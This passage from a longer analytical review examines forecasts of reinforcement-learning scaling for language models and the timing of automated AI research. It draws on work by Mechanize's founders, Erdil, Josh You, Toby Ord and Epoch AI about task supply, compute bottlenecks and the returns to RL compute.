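*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares RL with language models before GPT-3. Developers used to take a pretrained model and tune it separately for each task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on so much text that it could pick up a new task from a few examples, and it often beat the specially tuned models. Mechanize's founders expected the same change in RL once developers trained models on thousands of varied environments.

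Barnett and colleagues measured how much practice this would take by adding up the time people would need to do all the tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, they would take one person about six years of continuous work. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations. A run as large as the biggest pretraining runs would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the number of attempts per problem and of passes through the data stayed the same, the larger run would need about six thousand years of tasks. They rounded this to 10,000 years, roughly the human effort that went into *Grand Theft Auto V*. A developer could use the same compute on fewer tasks by having the model attempt each one more often, but would lose some of the variety the plan depends on.

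Engineers working at Mechanize's pace could not build 10,000 years of practice by hand. If all 35 people at the company each finished one task a week, they would make about 1,800 tasks in a year. For those tasks to add up to 10,000 years, each would have to take a person more than five years of non-stop work.

To get round this limit, the founders propose replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. The developer gives the model a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether the new program behaves exactly like the original. For example, a model might rebuild the library's whole lending system, and the grader would feed both versions the same loans and compare the fines. Existing software could supply an enormous number of such tasks, and long ones would make a model read carefully, notice its own mistakes and keep going. Mechanize has since built a similar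 test. Its GBA Eval, released in May 2026, gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) ("Google reported to be poaching an AI coding team").

Replication training has a weakness as preparation for research, because the right answer exists before the model starts. Barnett and colleagues doubted it would be the last method needed to automate all labour. They expected it to produce models that could finish complex software from a precise design but might still be poor at management and planning outside software.

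If the founders are right, spending more compute on the same narrow tasks improves performance on other tasks less and less, and adding new kinds of task restores the gains. Gains from RL could then flatten and recover several times before AI automates research. A developer could test this by holding compute fixed, widening the range of training tasks, and checking whether performance on unfamiliar tasks improves. The founders argued by analogy with pretraining and reported no such experiment.

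Each recovery may take more work than the last. A task is useful only if the best current models fail at it. Mechanize warns new engineers that their first ideas will probably be too easy and suggests making them ten times harder. The company already uses AI for part of the work. If AI improves at building tasks as fast as it improves at solving them, the shortage will ease by itself, as it does in *AI 2027*. If people still have to check the graders, the shortage could return with every new generation of models.

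### Why Erdil expected decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with roughly a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He did not think anyone had a capability trend that could be used to predict a date. Benchmarks did not measure the ability to do whole jobs, so he based his forecast on revenue.

He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He thought the growth rate would more likely fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. Internet companies' growth had slowed in a similar way. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly.

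This assumption explains most of the difference between a forecast of one decade and a forecast of several. Suppose that seven doublings remain and the next takes a year. At a constant growth rate, they take seven years. If the rate falls by 30% with each doubling, every doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and the seven take 26 years. Erdil wrote that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines, but that is too strong, because with a fall of 10% per doubling the seven take about ten years. His forecast is as sensitive to how doubling times change as the *AI 2027* supplement's was, although the supplement had them getting shorter.

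Revenue is also a slow way to detect automated research. It rises as companies across the economy adopt AI, but a laboratory could use AI to do research long before most companies adopt it. Erdil's date for the automation of remote work applies to AI research only if the two are about equally hard to automate, which he believed.

He reached a similar date by a second argument. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in agentic work such as online research. He inferred that AI doing all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaced. If chip prices followed existing trends, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains together. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's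 data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹.

Besiroglu gave Patel a simpler argument based on the previous decade. Developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained a major new ability about every three orders of magnitude, first in games, then in language, then in abstract reasoning. Besiroglu thought developers could afford perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would add about one major ability, but he could name several that might be missing, including coherence over long periods, agency, and a full grasp of images and other media.

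Patel replied that RL had just added reasoning for what looked like about 1% more compute, and asked why agency should need more. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed to take so little compute only because developers had spent years building the underlying models. Both points can be true, since RL can add agency soon if those models already contain most of what an agent needs; otherwise, better environments will help only after another long period of scaling. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar, newly released video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion.

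### Research as one job among many

Before they left Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett also disputed the idea that AI would automate science first and everything else later. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimated that research and development had produced about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings had produced about half. The United States also spent about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They concluded that AI would create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research.

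This is a reasonable estimate of where most of the money is, but it doesn't determine which job AI will learn first. An AI company profits from better AI even if research adds little to national productivity. It can also use its first capable systems for its own research while other firms are still deciding whether to buy them.

The essay's other argument is more relevant to the order of events. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The rest involved work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. They argued that AI would take over many more routine jobs before it could do all of this. Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers handle no toxic materials and do nearly all their work on computers.

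Erdil turned to AI research itself a little later. He thought that describing the job as writing code and reasoning about results left out much of the messiness of a real workplace. He also thought that experiment compute and data limited progress, and that many important software improvements worked only at large scale, so software progress might slow once compute growth did. He called these arguments "not very strong", but still gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

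### Ten times the labour, the same compute

Suppose a laboratory's AI systems give it ten times as much research labour, but it has no more chips. The extra researchers might design smaller and better experiments, in which case labour substitutes for compute, or they might have to wait for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula from economics to describe the possibilities between these extremes. If K is research compute and L is research labour, research effort is

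F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many researchers there are. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equal and γ is one half.

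| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 (hardly any substitution) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Erdil and Barnett pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They thought an elasticity this low in AI research would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold, but admitted they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

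Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to such a change by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

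They then repeated the estimate, this time counting how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could afford, because larger models may need larger experiments. Each unit of compute had become cheaper, but those experiments had grown so much that their cost rose faster than wages. The same 27 yearly observations now gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

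The two results are at opposite ends of the table, and the data are too poor to choose between them. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

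The elasticity strongly affects whether progress can become explosive after AI takes over research. Whitfill and Wu found that with σ below 1, software progress at fixed compute becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They considered that implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. The elasticity has less effect on when AI can first do the research, because it affects that date only through how much partly automated research speeds up the work before then. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out an intelligence explosion without ruling out SAR in the near future.

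### The replies

Patel argued to Besiroglu and Erdil that progress could be faster because better software both increases the number of AI researchers and reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Besiroglu agreed that running a model of the original GPT-4's ability had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. Patel's argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they always have to experiment near the frontier, it fails, because better software also makes the frontier models more capable and leaves the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run unchanged.

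Patel also cited a survey in which Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would fare with one-thirtieth of their compute. Patel first said they expected to make about a third of their usual progress, but he then gave different figures. The first figure implies an elasticity of about 2, meaning that labour easily substitutes for compute, if the two have equal weights in the formula. But it fits an elasticity of 0.7 just as well if compute has a weight of about 0.18, and unlimited labour could then raise research effort roughly 50-fold. A compute bottleneck might therefore take effect too late to prevent a large acceleration.

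Erdil objected that a researcher with fewer chips would still benefit from discoveries that others had made with more. Nobody has tested the effect of cutting the whole industry's compute by a factor of thirty. Besiroglu thought that laboratories had some relevant data, since they gave their pretraining teams different numbers of people and amounts of compute, but they had not published it.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the most extreme bottleneck. The AI Futures Project infers a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, well above the ceiling of 1.08 in the table's last row. That speed-up is compatible with every other row, including the one based on manufacturing.

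The AI Futures Project accepts part of the bottleneck argument, since its model includes experiment compute. But the model treats research taste separately, so AI that chooses better experiments can keep speeding up progress even after adding coders stops helping. Erdil and Besiroglu treated cognitive effort as a single input, which makes a ceiling on progress more likely. The two camps disagree partly about whether RL can teach taste, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute cannot settle that.

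People may also become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks it can already handle, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it can't be used to answer Erdil's objection, but it shows how gains from RL could be large and still do little for research if they were all in tasks that AI had already taken over.

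### Dates from 2025, evidence from 2026

Erdil told Patel in 2025 that he expected AI able to do literally everything in remote work around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years, or 20%, sooner. Barnett seems to have expected faster change. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account, reports that he expected American economic growth to exceed 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected that to take 30 to 35 years or more. The founders agreed about what RL needed, but Barnett and Erdil differed by about two decades over when AI would transform the economy.

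All of these figures predate the models of 2026 and are now historical. Besiroglu's move to DeepMind doesn't show whether he has changed his mind, since someone who expects full automation in 2040 has as much reason to work on better coding models as someone who expects it in 2028.

Epoch AI has never had a single institutional view, and Erdil said that many of his colleagues there expected automation much sooner than he did. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicted that the main trends, including those in compute and investment, would probably continue until 2030. It listed substantial automation of research among the developments that could make AI depart from those trends.

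Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, has since helped to quantify the feedback from AI to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, September 2026) gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. A 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. That increase combines a direct effect, which is usually weak because ideas get harder to find, with the effect of extra research done by the more capable models that better algorithms produce.

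Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Because the gains compound, ten points would multiply productivity by 2.4 at 9% and by 4 at 15%. But the team also found that the gain per point had been rising, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

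Both figures are rough, and AI could still automate research while compute is growing even if each ECI point raised research productivity by less than 15%. If gains from RL flattened and each improvement in algorithms brought fewer ECI points than before, each point would have to raise productivity by more than 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

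## Compute accounts and published curves: how soon reinforcement learning should yield less

Mechanize's founders first argued in May 2025 that RL would run short of good training tasks. That month, Josh You at Epoch AI estimated when developers would run short of extra compute for RL, which is easier to measure than the supply of good tasks. In October, Toby Ord analyzed how much capability each increase in compute adds.

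### The gap below the largest training runs

Josh You had only a few figures to work with. DeepSeek's R1 used roughly 6 × 10²³ operations for RL, which cost about $1 million, or about a fifth as much as pretraining its base model. Nvidia disclosed that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 chip-hours, which You converted to about 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain that model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ operations.

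RL runs were therefore between 100 and 1,000 times smaller than the largest training runs. At tenfold growth every four months, the rate from o1 to o3, RL compute would catch up in 8 to 12 months if the largest runs stopped growing. Because those runs were growing about fourfold a year, the wait is 10 to 15 months. By You's estimate, each tenfold increase in RL compute might take three to five months, which widens the range to between 7 and 20 months. He expected RL to catch up by 2026.

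The timing depends on the starting point as much as on the pace of growth. OpenAI has never published o1's RL compute, but o1 and R1 had similar test scores. If they also used similar amounts of RL compute, then o3, which used ten times as much as o1, was already within a factor of about 17 of the largest runs, and six months of growth would have closed the gap.

Once RL compute catches up with total training compute, it grows only fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. The projection covers only this slowdown in compute growth. Josh You had no evidence that a tenfold increase would improve models less than before, and he thought it very likely that o3 was not at the method's limit.

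He gave two reasons for caution about the figures. A strong reasoning model may have had little RL, because developers can first train it to imitate a better one. Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ operations of RL on Phi-4-reasoning, after training it on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers may also use far more compute to find out which problems and graders work than they use in the final run, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its published comparisons include that compute.

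### What RL's share of training compute became

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains how OpenAI raised RL's share of training compute partly by cutting pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million, raising later training's share from 1% to 9% without spending more on it. Epoch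 AI concluded in September 2025 that the growth in RL compute probably could not last "for much more than a year".

The evidence from 2026 points the same way but is less precise. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis (Dylan Patel, not the podcaster), wrote in January that the laboratories were concentrating on RL compute and getting major gains from it. Cursor, which makes coding tools, says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of its model's compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure includes further pretraining, so RL's own share is lower by an unknown amount. Cursor also started from an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained, and it wanted a coding specialist. A laboratory that builds a general model from scratch has more reasons to spend compute on pretraining.

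RL's share of cost also differs from its share of operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in RL, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so a developer that splits its money equally between the two would perform a third of its operations in RL.

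You's timing was right for xAI and plausible for the others, although no leading laboratory has published figures that would settle it. It is harder to say whether RL growth then fell to fourfold a year, because the largest training runs had grown more slowly than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while companies kept building data centres. A developer whose RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute could therefore increase the total faster than usual for a while.

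That spare room has limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports You's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work, including serving customers. After a catch-up of that kind, further growth depends on how fast a developer's total compute grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's growing threefold. These figures cover all of each company's computing, and each dollar also buys more compute than it did. The list also shows the industry's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Because RL consists largely of running the model, its compute may be growing somewhat faster in practice than raw operations suggest.

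The slowdown that You thought might follow had not appeared by April 2026, when time horizons were still growing fast. Outsiders can't tell whether that growth came from a continued rapid rise in RL compute or from better tasks and algorithms. Epoch AI found that capabilities had earlier begun to improve faster when developers started using more RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute, but these changes all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch's four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not concentrated on. The result therefore fits the view that RL improves mainly what developers train for.

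### How Ord read OpenAI's curves

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord examined how much an increase in RL compute improves performance. He started with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows RL compute and the other shows inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each axis covered about a 100-fold range. By November he had found a labelled version that confirmed this.

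With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 percentage points for inference and about 16.5 for RL. If RL adds half as much per tenfold increase, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes four tenfold increases in RL compute instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

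Ord then checked this ratio against later models. In OpenAI's graph for o3, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each. A second graph shows that o1 needed about three times as many tokens (words or fragments of words) to match o3. This fits the ratio, which implies that a tenfold increase in RL should be worth about a threefold increase in inference (half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale).

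GPT-5 improved on o3 by the same factor of three on two other tests, one of software repair and one of science questions. This supports the ratio only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which OpenAI has not said. Ord also had no training curves from other leading companies, but he argued that their models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them could be getting much better returns.

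The o3 graph is about as steep as the o1 graph, so OpenAI's curves don't show smaller gains from each successive tenfold increase in compute. Ord expects the nearly straight lines to be the middle part of a longer S-shaped curve.

The comparison with inference also holds only over a limited range. If 10,000 times more RL and 100 times more inference were always interchangeable, xAI could have skipped RL and let its base model run 100 times longer, which nobody expects to work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. It adds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not have managed with any amount of inference. The curves don't measure this second kind of gain, which research may depend on more than the first.

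### From the slopes to a GPT-sized step

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimated how much more RL compute would produce a gain of the same size. To compare pretraining with inference, he used earlier estimates by Andy Jones in 2021 and Epoch AI in 2023. Both suggest that 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases, gives about the same gain as 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need six, or 1,000,000 times the compute.

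Small errors in the slopes change the result a lot because the slopes determine the exponent. With the slopes as Ord read them from the o1 graphs, 16.5 and 30 points, a GPT-sized step needs about 280,000 times the RL instead of a million. The exchange rate between inference and pretraining matters more. Jones measured it on AI systems that play board games, and both estimates predate OpenAI's reasoning models. If 100 times more inference helps those models as much as 100 times more pretraining, a GPT-sized step needs only 10,000 times the RL.

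Ord's rate also appears to conflict with Epoch AI's claim a month earlier that tripling the compute spent after pretraining was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's rate, tripling RL compute helps only as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1.4. The two claims cover different parts of the curve and use partly different measures, but they can't both describe the same increase in RL.

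Another Epoch AI estimate, published in August 2025, offers a rough check. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central estimate of about 10. For Anthropic's models, the reasoning training itself and the longer thinking it allowed contributed about equally. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

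OpenAI's graph shows o1's RL compute increasing tenfold about three times. At Ord's rate, these increases are together worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, which is close to what Epoch AI found. The agreement is rough because Epoch AI's range is wide, its estimate includes the benefit of longer thinking, and it is unsure which base model some of the reasoning models came from. But it shows why one analyst can consider RL a bargain while another considers it a poor investment. The first increases in RL cost almost nothing, so they were worth making even though each helped less than a tenfold increase in pretraining would.

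### What the next increase costs

Suppose RL is a share *s* of a developer's training compute, and the developer multiplies RL by *k* while leaving pretraining alone. Total training compute is then multiplied by

1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

If RL is half of the total, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5. This is Ord's example, and the table applies the same formula to other shares.

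| RL's share of training compute | Total after 10 times the RL | Total after 100 times the RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 10.9 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |
| 85% | 8.7 times | 85 times |

The first row describes the situation around the time of o1. A developer that serves millions of users would rather add 9% to its training compute than triple the length of every answer. In the third row, the same improvement takes more than five times the original training compute. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a million-fold, which at most doubled total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by roughly a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a run a million times larger would need five 200,000-chip data centres for every chip xAI used. Ord calculated that it would also use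 five years of the world's electricity.

This argument is convincing evidence that RL alone will not produce another GPT-sized step soon, but weaker evidence that RL is nearly finished. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, a developer that spends half of its compute on RL can increase RL compute tenfold in about 15 months and a hundredfold in just under three years. Ord concluded in October that going much further had become too expensive. The November version allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, which fits the arithmetic better. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending a year later suggests that at least one developer could pay for the first of these jumps, if it chose to spend the new compute on RL.

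Ord's analysis, like You's, therefore supports flattening in the sense that compute growth slows, but Ord expected developers to choose to spend the money elsewhere.

He expected most of it to go to inference, partly because he believed the scaling of pretraining had stalled. That belief is now doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains, and Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If pretraining still works, developers can respond to weak returns from RL by moving compute back to pretraining.

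### How much a model can learn from a pass or fail

Ord made his other argument, about information, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), shortly before the essay on slopes. In pretraining, a model predicts a token and immediately learns what the token was. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, this gives it at most about 16 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.) A well-trained model can already guess most of what comes next, so Ord put the typical amount at about 3 bits.

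In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a pass or fail, which provides at most one bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the next used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens an attempt, the model gets no more than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a long software task of the kind METR uses takes about a million tokens, so the model gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that the move to RL had cut the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

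These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledged, because a model may not learn everything it could from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, as Beren Millidge also pointed out. It is nearly always useful to know whether a repair worked, but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a careless web comment. Developers can also award partial credit, although Ord doubted that this would add more than a few useful bits.

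Developers can avoid some of the waste by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. A pass or fail carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a system that first makes 16 attempts at a problem and drops it if the success rate is below 5% or above 80%. Otherwise it goes on to 128 attempts and trains only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%. Within those limits, each result carries at least 0.47 bits.

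The shortage of information does not by itself explain the shallow slope, though Ord's essay on slopes suggests a connection. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that if RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic scale moves to the right but stays just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if RL grows less efficient as it goes on. Ord agreed that the theory did not quite fit his observation.

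Longer attempts could help explain why RL's slope is shallower than pretraining's. During R1's training, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If capability then rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute adds half as much capability as it would at a fixed length. Ord offered this calculation tentatively. It would explain a slope half as steep as pretraining's, but he estimates that RL's is a third as steep.

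The reader expected the final figure to be lower than Ord's, with RL needing 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute. He also expected the slope to improve as compute became expensive, because developers would start to spend more on training data, which had cost more than compute when RL runs were small.

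If longer attempts are the cause, developers can partly remedy this by penalising unnecessary length. Microsoft AI did so for most of its training, with a stronger penalty on easier problems. This works when a model writes more than it needs to, but it can't shorten a research project whose result takes a week to come in, and AI research contains many such tasks. The information argument is therefore the one part of Ord's case that could support falling returns to each tenfold increase. It would do so only if attempts lengthened faster than they did when OpenAI drew its curves, as they might when developers move from competition problems to long projects.

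Ord drew a different conclusion from the shortage of information, suspecting that RL would keep producing great depth in the skills developers train and add little breadth elsewhere. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game and usually got worse at learning another. If he is right, a developer's coding scores could rise in a straight line while research taste hardly improved. His argument makes this plausible, but testing it would take experiments on transfer.

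### Epoch AI's reply and the newer curves

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that much of RL's benefit comes with longer and costlier outputs, but disagreed about how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and attributed the decline to smaller models that imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, and better software and chips.

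At that rate, a task could use 100 times the usual inference for the original price in two to three years. Epoch AI thought the trend might slow, since very small models may never make good agents and models trained to imitate others tend to be brittle. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of those models.

Falling costs address only half of Ord's argument. They make an existing ability cheap to use, but they are not evidence that the next increase in RL will produce a new one. The cost of inference may hardly delay SAR, because a laboratory might pay a very high price for the first system that could do its research. It would have more effect on how many automated researchers the laboratory could run, and so on how much they sped up progress afterwards.

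Epoch AI also questioned the slopes. Ord had read them from a few points on graphs from OpenAI, which had published few details. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small share of training compute, and it had probably improved its methods since. In small training experiments, a better algorithm has more than doubled the slope. If a developer could double it at full scale, RL's slope would match inference's, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI did not show that anyone had done so. It treated the 10,000 figure as uncertain and did not offer another.

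More curves have appeared since Ord wrote. Microsoft AI reported in June 2026 that its model kept improving along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale for thousands of RL steps. The model had seen no worked reasoning before RL began, and its final version scored 97% on AIME 2025. The trend also held for software repair, which matters more for automated coding than a mathematics competition does.

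Microsoft AI's results are good evidence that a second developer could keep RL going for a long time without an obvious bend in the curve, but they reveal little about how much improvement each unit of compute produces. The company plots progress against training steps, and during the run it raised the maximum length of an attempt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Later steps may therefore have used much more compute than early ones, which would make the line shallower if it were plotted against compute. Microsoft AI also changed the base model partway through, improved its algorithms as it went, and restarted after training had collapsed, so the straight line partly reflects its engineers' work.

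In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel told Amodei that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw scores rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, and that this was the same scaling it had seen in pretraining. Amodei can see data that Ord can't, but he also has a company to promote. His statement is evidence against returns already falling, but Ord's curves were straight too. To refute Ord, Anthropic would have to publish how steep its lines are.

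### What the curves can't show about research

A training curve shows how scores on one test change as a developer adds compute, with the method and the training tasks held fixed. It can't be used to predict the gains from a better algorithm or better tasks, because either one starts a new curve. Epoch AI noted that much of the effort since o3 had gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and coding. A company that does this may make its models much more useful without changing their AIME curve.

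The choice of test matters for the same reason. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models and found that the reasoning models scored higher on about 90% of benchmarks, and by more than five percentage points on most. They showed almost no gain at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suspected that the difference depended partly on how easily developers could check the answers, but it found exceptions, including a test of creative, open-ended answers on which reasoning models did well. Nobody has published a curve showing how a model's ability to choose good experiments changes with more RL.

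You and Ord therefore both leave the date of automated research open. You projected the growth of an input, and Ord estimated how much that input improves performance on competition problems and a few other tests. To derive a date from either, a forecaster would also need to know how many more tenfold increases in RL, with today's methods, it would take to get from current models to AC or SAR.

The date depends heavily on how many more tenfold increases in RL compute are needed. Suppose RL reached half of a laboratory's training compute at the start of 2026, total training compute grows fourfold a year, and all the growth goes to RL. The laboratory would then complete the first tenfold increase in spring 2027 and the third in mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's three August medians for AC, from November 2027 to January 2030, all fall between those dates.

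## Training experiments: ceilings, efficiency and transfer

Ord had to estimate his slopes from graphs of training runs that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat. Researchers with smaller budgets have run RL experiments in which they change one part of the training at a time and publish the numbers. They can follow a curve until it levels off and test a model on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

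### A curve that levels off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 400,000 chip-hours of such experiments. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. After every 100 training steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 similar problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded.

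Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this pass rate traced an S. It rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The team fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute used for RL, R is the pass rate at that compute and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. The midpoint, C_mid, is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint.

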